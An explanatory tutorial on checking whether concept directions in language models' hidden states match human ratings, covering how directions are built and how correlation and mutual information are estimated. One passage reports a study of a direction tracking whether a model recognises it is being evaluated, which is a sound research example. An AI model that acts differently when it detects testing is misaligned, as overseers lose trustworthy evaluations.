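# Testing whether directions in a language model's hidden states match human ratings of a concept

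## What is a concept direction, and what does a human rating measure?

A concept direction is a line through the space of a language model's internal numbers along which some property of text, such as pleasantness or truth, seems to vary. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), compute a long list of numbers for each token, and use these numbers to predict the next token. Researchers who study these lists often find a direction that lines up with a property people recognise, and they name the direction after that property. To check whether the name fits, they can ask people to rate the same texts for the property and see whether texts further along the direction get higher ratings.

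A small example with invented figures has all the parts of a real test. Suppose five people rate four sentences for pleasantness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the model holds only two numbers for each sentence, where a real model holds thousands.

| Sentence | Average rating | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| My sister got the job. | 4.6 | (3, 1) | 3.0 |
| The bread came out well. | 3.8 | (1, 2) | 2.0 |
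| The bus was late again. | 2.2 | (−1, −2) | −2.0 |
| Our landlord kept the deposit. | 1.4 | (−3, −1) | −3.0 |

The two numbers are the sentence's hidden state. The direction is an arrow of length 1, here (0.8, 0.6). A sentence's score is the projection of its hidden state onto that arrow, which is the dot product of the two. We multiply them entry by entry and add the results, so the first sentence scores 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0. The scores rank the four sentences exactly as the raters did. How much this agreement tells us depends on where the arrow came from and what question the raters were answering.

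### Layers, tokens and scores

A language model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer, so a single sentence produces many of them. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, write $h_i^{(l)}(x)$ for the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$ when the model reads text $x$. Their layer 0 is the embedding layer, where a token's vector doesn't yet reflect its context. Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 more layers after that, so a ten-token sentence produces 330 hidden states, and researchers have to choose which to use.

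Many researchers use the hidden state at the last token, since these models read from left to right and only the last state can draw on the whole text. Others average the states over all the tokens. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) put each text in a template that asks about the concept, with wording like "the happiness of the scenario is", and used the state at the token just before the model's answer. On a task of judging how happy a scenario is, that position worked well in the middle and later layers, and the word "happiness" also worked well in the middle layers. But a state taken just before an answer about happiness may encode the model's answer to the question, which isn't obviously the same as what the model represents when it reads the sentence without being asked about it.

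The choice of layer matters too. A direction is specific to the layer it came from, so "the model's valence direction" is shorthand for a direction at one layer, read from one token position. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) compares layers in two open models. In Gemma-4-E4B, the overall arrangement of hidden states stays similar from layer to layer, even where the main axis of variation stops tracking pleasantness. In Apertus-8B, the axis keeps changing through the late layers, but its agreement with pleasantness stays high.

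Once those choices are made, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{h(x)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $v$ is the direction and dividing by its length turns it into a unit vector. Some researchers first subtract the average hidden state from $h(x)$. That moves every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking alone. Others also divide by the length of $h(x)$, which gives the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and can change the ranking.

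### Three ways to get a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Sort the texts into two classes, average the hidden states in each, and subtract:

$$v = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}$$

If the first two sentences in the small example are labeled pleasant and the other two unpleasant, the formula gives (2, 1.5) − (−2, −1.5) = (4, 3), which scaled to length 1 is the (0.8, 0.6) used above. The formula uses only each sentence's class, so the difference between a rating of 4.6 and one of 3.8 doesn't affect the result.

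Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built a pleasantness direction this way for each of seven open models. Their corpus had 224 short first-person passages about good states such as relief and serenity, and 224 about bad ones such as dread, all written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They averaged each passage's hidden states over its tokens at the middle layer and took the difference between the two class means. Then they removed from this difference the ten directions along which 96 neutral passages varied most, to reduce the influence of ordinary variation in prose. No person rated the passages; each counts as positive or negative according to the state Claude wrote it to capture.

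Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, build directions from pairs of antonyms instead of classes of passages, and use only the embedding layer. For a kind–cruel direction, they subtract the vector for one word from the vector for its antonym, scale the result to length 1, and average over ten antonym pairs. The labels are the researchers' choice of antonyms.

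A linear probe can use the ratings themselves. It is a model with one weight per entry of the hidden state, which training adjusts until the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the rating $y_i$:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_i \left(y_i - w\cdot h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The weights $w$, scaled to length 1, are the direction. The constant $b$ accounts for the scale's midpoint, and the last term is a penalty that keeps the weights small. With this penalty, the method is called ridge regression. If the labels are two classes, logistic regression serves the same purpose. In the miniature, with no penalty, the probe's direction is (0.95, 0.32), and its scores are exactly proportional to how far each rating lies from 3. This exact fit is less impressive than it seems, because a probe with more weights than rated texts can usually fit any ratings.

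Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels at all. Its first component is the direction along which the hidden states vary most:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1}\ \sum_i \left((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\right)^2$$

For the four sentences, this direction is (0.85, 0.53) and accounts for 87% of the variance. It is close to the other two directions because these numbers happen to vary mainly in pleasantness.

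That no longer holds if we add a third number to each hidden state that tracks sentence length, +5 for the first and last sentences and −5 for the two in the middle. The first component then points entirely along length, and the new job and the lost deposit get the same score. The difference of means doesn't change, because each class contains one long and one short sentence. If both pleasant sentences are the long ones instead, the difference of means becomes (4, 3, 10), which is mostly length, but it still ranks all four sentences exactly as the raters did.

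Ribeiro and colleagues, who study how to tell working programs from faulty ones, describe the trade-off between PCA and the difference of means in general terms. PCA misses the concept if something else varies more, while the difference of means captures every property that differs systematically between the classes, including unwanted ones.

Zou and colleagues got around the first problem by running PCA on differences between the hidden states of paired texts. They subtracted one hidden state in each pair from the other, scaled the differences to a common length, and took the first principal component, which they call a "reading vector". If the two texts in a pair differ only in the concept, the subtraction cancels what they share. They found that 5 to 128 pairs were typically enough and that random pairing without labels often worked.

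The order of subtraction within a pair affects what PCA finds. Subtracting the third sentence from the first and the fourth from the second gives (4, 3) both times. PCA begins by subtracting the average, which here leaves only zeros. If we reverse one subtraction, the differences are (4, 3) and (−4, −3), and the first component is exactly (0.8, 0.6). Random pairing already mixes the orders. When Zou and colleagues know which member of each pair is which (one prompt asks for honesty, the other for dishonesty), they reverse the sign of every second difference.

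A handful of pairs is very little data for vectors with thousands of entries. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs performed much worse than average, which they attribute to samples where a superficial feature dominated the first component.

Researchers also combine these methods. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a corpus of emotion-labeled texts to compute a difference of means between each of 27 emotions and neutral text. They ran PCA on the 27 vectors, then fitted a ridge regression to predict pleasantness scores from the components. They got these scores by asking the model how pleasant each emotion is, so they could still use human word ratings as a test.

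### Which end is up

PCA doesn't determine the sign of the direction it finds. The formula squares every projection, so $v$ and $-v$ give the same total, and the software may return either. In the miniature example, (−0.85, −0.53) is as correct as (0.85, 0.53), but it gives the sister's new job the lowest score of the four. A probe or a difference of means avoids this problem because it uses labels that specify which end is positive.

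Fixing the sign takes a little outside information. One method is to pick anchor items, texts whose place on the scale nobody would dispute, and flip the direction if they score on the wrong side. Zou and colleagues use binary labels on the texts that went into the PCA. Ribeiro and colleagues take a majority vote over labelled examples, separately at each layer. These labels add only one bit of information per layer, but the method is no longer entirely label-free. The anchors should come from outside the test set. If a researcher picks the sign that agrees best with the test ratings, the agreement can never be negative, so a worthless direction will always look slightly good.

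### Where the ratings come from

Human raters sometimes reverse scales too. Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, recruited people online to rate words from 1 (happy) to 9 (unhappy). They later reversed the scale so that higher numbers mean happier. In about 9% of cases, a rater's answers still ran opposite to the average for the same words, for example by rating "jail" as very happy, and Warriner and colleagues reversed those answers. In the published norms, "jail" is rated 1.91, "industry" 5.07 and "free" 8.25.

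This scale measures valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant something is. It is usually paired with arousal, which runs from calm to excited. On the arousal scale, "statue" is rated 2.82 and "sex" 7.60. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) traces both scales to work from the 1950s on the semantic differential, in which people rated words between pairs of opposites and a few dimensions accounted for much of the variation. Valence and arousal are meant to be separate, so that a flower is pleasant and calm, a party is pleasant and lively, and a murderer is unpleasant and not at all calm. In practice they are linked, since Warriner and colleagues found that very pleasant and very unpleasant words both tend to be more arousing than neutral ones.

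A published rating is an average across raters. Most words in the 2013 norms had 18 to 30 raters, who each rated about 350 words in about 14 minutes, or roughly 2.4 seconds a word. To test how stable such averages are, researchers randomly split the raters into two halves, average each half's ratings for each word, and correlate the two sets of averages, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Warriner and colleagues got .914 for valence but only .689 for arousal.

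Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, reports .99 and .98 for a lexicon of about 55,000 words and phrases, with only about eight raters per term. Warriner and colleagues asked people how they felt while reading each word, whereas Mohammad asked them to choose the answer that most English speakers would agree with, on a seven-step scale from −3 to 3 (later rescaled to run from −1 to 1). He also mixed in control questions with known answers and discarded anyone who got more than a fifth of them wrong. All of this pushes raters towards a consensus, so part of the gain in stability may come from asking about the consensus. An earlier edition of the lexicon, by Mohammad (2018), replaced rating scales with best–worst scaling, in which people see a few words at a time and pick the highest and the lowest.

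Emotion ratings of sentences also depend on whose feeling is being rated. A headline about Italy beating France in a World Cup final may be neutral for the journalist who writes it and upsetting for a reader in Paris. For *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn (2022) therefore had 10,062 sentences rated twice on five-point scales, once for the writer's emotion and once for an average reader's reaction, with five raters each time. The reader version gave stronger ratings and somewhat better agreement. Its individual raters correlated with the average at .738 for valence and .595 for arousal, though these correlations are slightly inflated because each rater's own answer is part of the average. A direction called "valence" could match one set of ratings better than the other, so a test result is hard to interpret without knowing which set was used.

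Binary labels carry less information than human ratings because they only put a text on one side of a line. An average rating also gives the text's distance from the middle, and the spread between raters shows how much they disagreed. But ratings of how pleasant the word "industry" is depend on who is asked, while a label can record something that doesn't, such as whether a program passes its tests.

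Except in contrived cases, every one of these methods returns a direction. PCA finds a first component in random noise, and a probe ends up with weights whatever numbers it is trained on. If a coin toss splits the four sentences of the miniature example into the first and third against the second and fourth, the difference of means is (2, −1). The split reflects no property of the sentences, yet the scores along (2, −1) correlate with the pleasantness ratings at 0.89. Someone could call this direction "valence" because of that correlation, even though it arose by chance. Showing that a direction's name is right therefore takes more evidence than a correlation like this one.

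## What do correlation and mutual information each detect?

The 0.89 in the coin-toss example is a Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points would lie to a straight line if we plotted each sentence's rating against its score. Mutual information is broader. It measures how much the score narrows down the rating, whatever the shape of the relationship, even if the rating rises and then falls as the score increases. Some relationships therefore have zero correlation but high mutual information, and a few outlying texts can produce a high correlation with little mutual information.

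### Lines, ranks and pairs

For scores $s_i$ and ratings $y_i$, with averages $\bar s$ and $\bar y$, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The top of the fraction grows when texts with above-average scores also have above-average ratings. Dividing by the bottom keeps $r$ between −1 and 1. In the four-sentence example, the top is 12.8 and the bottom is 12.9, so the original direction has a correlation of 0.99. Stretching all the scores or adding a constant to them doesn't change $r$, but reversing the direction flips its sign. The square of $r$ is the share of the variance in the ratings that a straight-line fit accounts for, so a correlation of 0.72 corresponds to 52%.

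Spearman correlation replaces every score and rating with its rank and applies the Pearson formula to the ranks. It measures how consistently ratings rise as scores rise, regardless of how much they rise. Suppose five texts score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and their ratings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The Spearman correlation is 1 because the scores and ratings are in the same order, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.88 because the last score is too high for the five points to lie on a straight line.

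Equal steps along a direction may not match equal steps on a rating scale, so Spearman correlation is probably a safer default than Pearson. The choice hardly matters for Gaussian (bell-curve) data, where a Pearson correlation of 0.72 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.70. *An information theoretic approach to statistical dependence* (2009) covers the relationship between the two for such data.

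The choice of measure matters more when some texts score far from the rest. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found a correlation of 0.72 between a direction in Gemma 2 27B and human valence ratings. An earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 0.81. Hollowell suggests that part of the gap comes from how the emotions are spread along the direction in each model. Claude's most pleasant emotions form a detached cluster far along it, which raises a Pearson correlation, while Gemma's are spread evenly. This explanation is based on a published plot, and Spearman correlations for both models would be a better check.

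Sometimes the labels are only two classes, such as pleasant and unpleasant. A common measure is then AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simpler meaning than its name suggests. If we pick one text at random from each class, AUROC is the chance that the positive one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_+ = s_-)$$

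A value of 1 means that every pleasant text scores higher than every unpleasant one, and random scores give 0.5 on average. In the four-sentence example, the original direction has a value of 1. The coin-toss direction has a value of 0.875 because it ties one of the four possible pairs and ranks the other three correctly.

AUROC needs no threshold and doesn't depend on how many texts are in each class. A value below 0.5 also shows that a direction ranks the two classes in reverse. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates benchmark questions from ordinary users' messages. They took the direction and its sign from 16 pairs of short prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. The best layer in each of six open models had an AUROC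 above 0.7 on the realistic prompts. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, AUROC fell below 0.5, which means the direction from the short prompts ranked the realistic ones in reverse.

### Counting in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a rating is before we see the score. If the rating $y$ occurs with probability $p(y)$, the entropy is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If two ratings are equally common, the entropy is 1 bit. If nine are equally common, it is 3.17 bits, and if every text has the same rating, it is 0. Some researchers use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

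Mutual information is the drop in entropy once we know the score:

$$I(S;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid S) = \sum_{s,y} p(s,y)\log_2\frac{p(s,y)}{p(s)\,p(y)}$$

Here $H(Y\mid S)$ is the entropy that remains in the rating once the score is known, averaged over the scores. The second form compares how often each combination of score and rating occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated. Swapping the score and the rating doesn't change the result. *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient* (Kinney and Atwal, 2013) explains that mutual information is never negative and is zero only when the score and the rating are independent.

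In the first example, raters call half of 200 sentences pleasant. We put a threshold on the score and count how often the resulting labels match the raters' labels.

| | Score above threshold | Score below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rated pleasant | 80 | 20 |
| Rated unpleasant | 20 | 80 |

Before we see the score, the rating is a coin toss, so its entropy is 1 bit. Afterwards, a guess based on the score is wrong 20% of the time whichever side the sentence falls on. Writing $H(0.2)$ for the entropy of a 20–80 split, we get

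$$I = 1 - H(0.2) = 1 - \left(0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.2} + 0.8\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.8}\right) = 1 - 0.72 = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

A score that is right 80% of the time provides only 0.28 bits of mutual information. Guessing would already be right half the time, and the errors remove a lot of information because we don't know which sentences they affect. At 90% agreement, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, almost double.

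The Pearson correlation in this table is 0.6. For two variables that each split the items in half, *Correlation Distance and Bounds for Mutual Information* (2013) gives the mutual information in bits as $I = 1 - H\!\left(\frac{1+r}{2}\right)$. The result is the same for $r = -0.6$ and $r = 0.6$, so a score that is wrong four times in five also has 0.28 bits of mutual information.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) helped make mutual information popular in work on probes by arguing that a probe should estimate it. The paper relies on the data-processing inequality, the theorem that transforming a variable can lose information about something else but never add any. The score is a transformation of the hidden state, so it can't contain more information about the rating than the hidden state does. Cutting the score at a threshold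 can lose more information but can't add any.

The same theorem creates a problem for hidden states, which are themselves a transformation of the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues show that if a model gives every sentence different hidden states, those states contain exactly as much information about any label, including valence, as the sentence does. The same is true of a single score if no two sentences share exactly the same value. In practice, researchers group scores into ranges or smooth over neighbouring ones, so they measure the information in a coarser version of the score. This is more useful for testing a direction, but the result depends on how coarse that version is.

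### A relation that correlation misses

Now suppose the score takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the rating is always the square of the score.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average score is 0, and the products of score and rating are −1, 0 and 1, which cancel, so the Pearson correlation is 0. The Spearman correlation is also 0, and if we treat the ratings as two classes, AUROC is 0.5. None of the three measures detects the relationship, even though the score completely determines the rating.

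Mutual information picks this up. The rating is 1 two times in three and 0 otherwise, and no uncertainty remains once we know the score, so

$$I = H(Y) - 0 = \tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{3}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2 3 = 0.92 \text{ bits}$$

Human ratings of emotion have a milder version of this shape. In the norms of Warriner and colleagues, arousal tends to rise towards both ends of the valence scale. A direction that tracked valence perfectly would therefore share information with arousal ratings, and a researcher who looked only at mutual information might name it "arousal". Plotting the two would make the curve obvious. The distance of each score from the middle would correlate with arousal, which is a real finding about the direction, but it doesn't mean that arousal rises from one end of the direction to the other.

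### Turning a correlation into bits

In one special case, correlation and mutual information are two ways of writing the same number. If scores and ratings together follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, then

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 - r^2\right)$$

Studies of emotion directions found correlations of 0.67 for arousal and 0.72 for valence in Gemma 2 27B, and 0.81 for valence in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

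| Pearson correlation | $1 - r^2$ | Mutual information if Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.43 bits |
| 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.77 bits |

Raising $r$ from 0.72 to 0.81 increases the mutual information by almost half. Near the top of the scale, the same increase in $r$ adds far more. The formula goes to infinity as $r$ approaches 1 because specifying a continuous quantity exactly takes infinitely many bits.

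Reducing scores and ratings to two-way labels loses information. For Gaussian scores and ratings with a correlation of 0.72, the formula gives a mutual information of 0.53 bits. If we split both at their medians, the score and rating are both above or both below their medians for 76% of texts, and the mutual information falls to 0.20 bits. This makes a result in bits for binary labels hard to compare with one for full ratings, even for the same direction.

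Kinney and Atwal also use the conversion in reverse. Solving for $r^2$ gives $1 - 2^{-2I}$, which puts mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1. In the squared example, 0.92 bits converts to a correlation of 0.85, though the actual correlation is zero. The converted value is easier to read than bits, but it isn't evidence of a correlation of that size in the data.

The formula can be far off for ratings that aren't Gaussian, according to *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010), which corrects an earlier claim that the formula gives the minimum mutual information for any data. It gives a minimum only if the scores and the ratings each have a Gaussian distribution. With other distributions, mutual information can be close to zero while the correlation is close to 1, although Foster and Grassberger expect this in practice only with outliers.

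In a less extreme case, suppose score and rating are unrelated within a cloud of 95 texts, and another five texts form a second such cloud, ten within-cloud standard deviations higher on both. The Pearson correlation is then about 0.83, which the formula would convert to 0.83 bits. But the score is informative about the rating only because it identifies a text's cloud, so the mutual information is at most $H(0.05)$, or 0.29 bits. The Spearman correlation, about 0.14, better reflects that the direction separates five unusual texts but doesn't predict the ratings of the rest.

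Using ranks also fixes the lower bound on mutual information. Foster and Grassberger calculated the least mutual information possible for each Spearman correlation, and their result holds for any continuous distributions of scores and ratings. A Spearman correlation of 0.72 guarantees at least 0.34 nats, or 0.49 bits. High mutual information doesn't guarantee a high Spearman correlation, though, since the squared example has 0.92 bits and a Spearman correlation of 0.

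### Sign and order

Relabelling the ratings doesn't change their mutual information with the scores, as long as different ratings keep different labels. This is a serious limitation for testing a concept direction, although Kinney and Atwal treat it as a strength because the measure doesn't favour one shape of relation over another. Here are three ways in which ratings of 1, 2 and 3, again equally common, could match the scores −1, 0 and 1.

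| Ratings at scores −1, 0 and 1 | Pearson correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 1.58 bits |
| 3, 1, 2 | −0.5 | 1.58 bits |

All three rows have the highest mutual information possible with three equally common ratings. Ratings of the concept rise with the score in the first row and fall in the second. In the third, the middle scores go with the lowest ratings, so ratings don't consistently rise or fall as the score increases.

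Mutual information can hide a change of sign in real models too. Hollowell correlated the second principal component of Gemma's emotion vectors with human arousal ratings across layers, keeping the same sign convention throughout. The correlation was 0.44 at layer 16, −0.41 at layer 26 and 0.67 at layer 31. The Gaussian formula would give 0.16 bits for layer 16 and 0.13 bits for layer 26, so a plot of mutual information by layer would show two similar, modest values but not the reversal between them. Reporting the size of the correlation without its sign would also hide the reversal.

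Calling a direction "valence" implies that texts further along it are more pleasant. Only a signed measure, such as correlation, can support that claim. Mutual information can be high when the claim is true, but also when the direction is reversed, when the relationship is U-shaped, or when position along the direction predicts the rating but in no consistent order.

### When to report both

For an ordered concept, the main statistic should be a correlation, with its sign, or AUROC if the labels are binary. Mutual information is useful when a curved relation is plausible, as it is for arousal. If the relation is close to a straight line with Gaussian scatter, mutual information adds nothing, because the formula above already gives it from the correlation. Comparing the estimated mutual information with the formula's value is a useful check, though estimates from small samples tend to be too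 high. A large gap in either direction is a reason to look at a scatter plot.

Foster and Grassberger show what such a plot can reveal in data on genes. They compared the activity of one cancer gene with that of 12,599 others under 336 conditions. Two of the genes had Spearman correlations below 0.1 with the cancer gene but high mutual information. The plots suggested two populations of cells with very different properties, and in one of them the genes were also linearly correlated. A collection of texts could easily hide similar groups. For example, a direction might track pleasantness in product reviews but separate news reports by topic. A single correlation over both genres would mix these two relations, while a plot with one colour per genre would show them separately.

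Correlation and mutual information can also both show little relationship. Heidari and colleagues tested whether scores along their direction predict how plainly a model says that it is being tested, which another language model rated from 0 to 3. Across all models and layers, the absolute Spearman correlation stayed below 0.19, and mutual information, which they added to catch nonlinear relations, stayed below 0.04 nats. The low mutual information makes a U-shaped relation less likely, which the low correlation could not do alone. But the highest value either measure could reach is unusually low here, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses were rated 0.

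### How many bits were possible?

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the labels. That entropy is about 0.34 bits in Olmo3-32B, the model with the most varied judge scores, and only 0.02 bits in Nemotron3-49B. A value of 0.04 nats (0.06 bits) would be 17% of the maximum for Olmo3-32B, which doesn't sound negligible. Spearman correlation is also capped when few scores differ. If only 6% of responses score above 0, even a direction that ranked them all at one end would reach only about 0.41. Comparison with random directions gives better evidence that the link is weak. Random directions had similar peak mutual information in all six models, and the tested directions had a higher peak Spearman correlation than random ones in only two.

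To compare results across sets of labels, researchers divide mutual information by the entropy of the labels:

$$U = \frac{I(S;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

This normalised mutual information, also called the uncertainty coefficient, is the share of the uncertainty about the labels that knowing the score removes. It runs from 0 to 1. In the 200-sentence example it is 28%, because knowing the score removes 0.28 bits of the labels' 1 bit of uncertainty.

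*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) gives an example where normalised mutual information keeps readers from overrating a probe's accuracy. The probe predicted grammatical properties of Latin words with an average accuracy of just over 65%, but always guessing the most common value would have done about as well, and the normalised mutual information was roughly zero.

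The percentage depends on which entropy we divide by. In the squared example, dividing by the entropy of the ratings gives 100%, because the score determines the rating. Dividing by the entropy of the scores, 1.58 bits, gives 58%, because a rating of 1 doesn't tell us whether the score was −1 or 1. For a test against human ratings, the entropy of the ratings is the natural choice. But it requires ratings in categories, and the entropy of an average rating depends on how finely we divide the scale, so the conversion to a correlation works better for continuous ratings.

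Mutual information is the natural measure when labels have no order. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), the labels are nine concepts, including bread, fear and programming. The researchers added a direction for one concept to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model which concept they had injected. They read the model's answer at a late layer. The mutual information between the injected concept and the answer reached 1.66 bits. Nine equally common concepts have an entropy of $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits, so the normalised value is $1.66 / 3.17$, or 52%.

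That was the best of 24 combinations of question wording and background text. With a more literal description of the experiment, the same model reached 1.05 bits (33%) when the prompt included a document arguing that models can introspect, and 0.61 bits (19%) without any document.

The 52% is a share of the maximum mutual information, which can differ from the share of correct answers. A model that could only sort the nine concepts into three groups of three, and guessed within each group, would have 1.58 bits, half the maximum, but would be right a third of the time. In the 52% result, the model named programming correctly in 99.9% of cases, death in 89% and truth in 86%, but it never identified cats or bread.

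Consistent mistakes also raise the mutual information, because they help someone who has the full table of answers work out which concept Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected. In the 33% result, the model answered "death" in only 6% of the cases where death was injected, less often than its average of 11% across all nine concepts. When fear was injected, it answered "death" more often than "fear". A model that swapped the nine names in a fixed way, answering "bread" for cats and "love" for bread, would score the full 3.17 bits even though all its answers were wrong.

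## How much mutual information can a small set of ratings show?

The formula for mutual information needs the probability of every combination of score and rating. Researchers have to estimate these probabilities from the texts that people have rated, and there may be only a few dozen. If scores and ratings are unrelated, their true mutual information is zero, but the simplest estimate from so few texts is almost always above zero. With 45 texts and five ranges for each variable, it averages about 0.3 bits, roughly what we calculated for a score that is right 80% of the time. Correlation mostly avoids this problem, since the correlation between unrelated scores and ratings averages zero in samples of any size.

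### Sorting scores and ratings into bins

The simplest method is binning. We divide the scores into $a$ ranges and the ratings into $b$ ranges, count the texts in each combination, and treat the proportions as if they were the true probabilities:

$$\hat I = \sum_{i,j} \frac{n_{ij}}{N}\,\log_2\frac{N\,n_{ij}}{n_i\,m_j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts, $n_{ij}$ is the number in score bin $i$ and rating bin $j$, and $n_i$ and $m_j$ are the totals for score bin $i$ and rating bin $j$. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate. *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) explains that it has two sources of error. Binning ignores differences between texts in the same bin, and the observed proportions differ from the true probabilities.

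These errors usually bias the estimate in opposite directions. With a single bin for all the scores, the estimate is zero whatever the data. With one text per bin, the bin identifies the text and therefore its rating, so the estimate equals the full entropy of the ratings, even for a meaningless direction. The errors cancel at some bin size between these extremes, but it's hard to know which. In *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, Ross (2014) simulated two kinds of data with 10,000 points each and the same mix of labels. The best bin size was about 100 points for one and 600 for the other because the distributions had different shapes, so no rule based only on the number of items could have picked both.

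### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

The cause is easiest to see with entropy. Small samples tend to look less varied than their source, so entropy estimated from them is too low on average. If we toss a fair coin twice, the tosses match half the time, and the observed proportions then give an entropy of 0. The other half of the time they give 1 bit, so the estimate averages 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit. With $r$ categories and $N$ observations, the average shortfall is approximately $(r-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ bits, where $\ln 2$ converts nats to bits.

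Mutual information is the entropy of the scores plus the entropy of the ratings, minus the entropy of the pairs. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, combines the three shortfalls. The pairs have $ab$ categories, so their entropy has the largest shortfall, and subtracting it pushes the result up:

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{-(a-1)-(b-1)+(ab-1)}{2N\ln 2} = \frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

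For 45 texts and 5 by 5 bins, the estimated entropy of the score-rating pairs is 0.38 bits too low, while those of the scores and the ratings are each only 0.06 bits too low. Together, these errors make the estimated mutual information about 0.26 bits too high. More texts or fewer bins reduce this error.

| Bins | 45 texts | 200 texts | 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 0.02 bits | 0.004 bits | 0.001 bits |
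| 3 by 3 | 0.06 bits | 0.01 bits | 0.003 bits |
| 5 by 5 | 0.26 bits | 0.06 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 10 by 10 | 1.30 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.06 bits |

The formula is an approximation, and it is less accurate when each combination of bins holds few texts. The 5 by 5 case has only 1.8 texts per combination on average. If every score bin and every rating bin holds nine texts, the exact average mutual information over all possible shuffles of the ratings is 0.31 bits, a fifth more than the formula gives.

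Bâ proposes subtracting the bias from the estimate. The bias is fixed for a given number of texts and bins, so subtracting it shifts the estimate without reducing its noise. The full correction assumes that every combination of bins occurs in the data. When some are missing, *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) replaces $(a-1)(b-1)$ with an effective number. Under random shuffling, about three of the 25 combinations in our example would be empty.

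With very fine bins, no correction helps. If each of the 45 scores has its own bin and the ratings have five equal bins, the plug-in estimate is always 2.32 bits. The formula gives a bias of 2.82 bits, and subtracting it leaves an impossible −0.50 bits. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), which studies small networks rather than language models, reports the same failure for four standard corrections. It recommends reporting the number of occupied bins divided by the number of samples, and treating a ratio close to 1 as a warning. However, a low ratio is not enough to make a small estimate believable. With five score bins and 45 texts, the ratio is only 0.11, but the bias is still large compared with most results in this field.

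### Measuring distances instead

Kraskov and colleagues avoid bins by looking at each text's nearest neighbours. We first put scores and ratings on comparable scales, then plot the texts with score on one axis and rating on the other. For each text, we find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two texts is the larger of their gap in score and their gap in rating. We then count how many texts are closer than this in score alone ($n_s$) and in rating alone ($n_y$). The estimate in nats is

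$$\hat I = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \big\langle \psi(n_s+1) + \psi(n_y+1) \big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets average over texts and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for all but small numbers.

Suppose $k$ is 3 and, for one of our 45 texts, seven others are within the distance on score and seven on rating. If score and rating were unrelated, we would expect only about one text to be that close on both, but three are. This text contributes 0.69 nats, or 0.99 bits, to the average. The distances are small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, so the resolution adapts to the data.

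Kraskov and colleagues found that the estimate averages zero for unrelated variables with every distribution they tried. They called this result very surprising and could not prove that it always holds. Individual estimates still scatter around zero and can be negative. They recommend a $k$ of 2 to 4 for measuring mutual information. A larger $k$ reduces the scatter but blurs fine detail. That detail doesn't matter when testing only whether two variables are related, so for such tests they suggest a $k$ as high as half the number of items.

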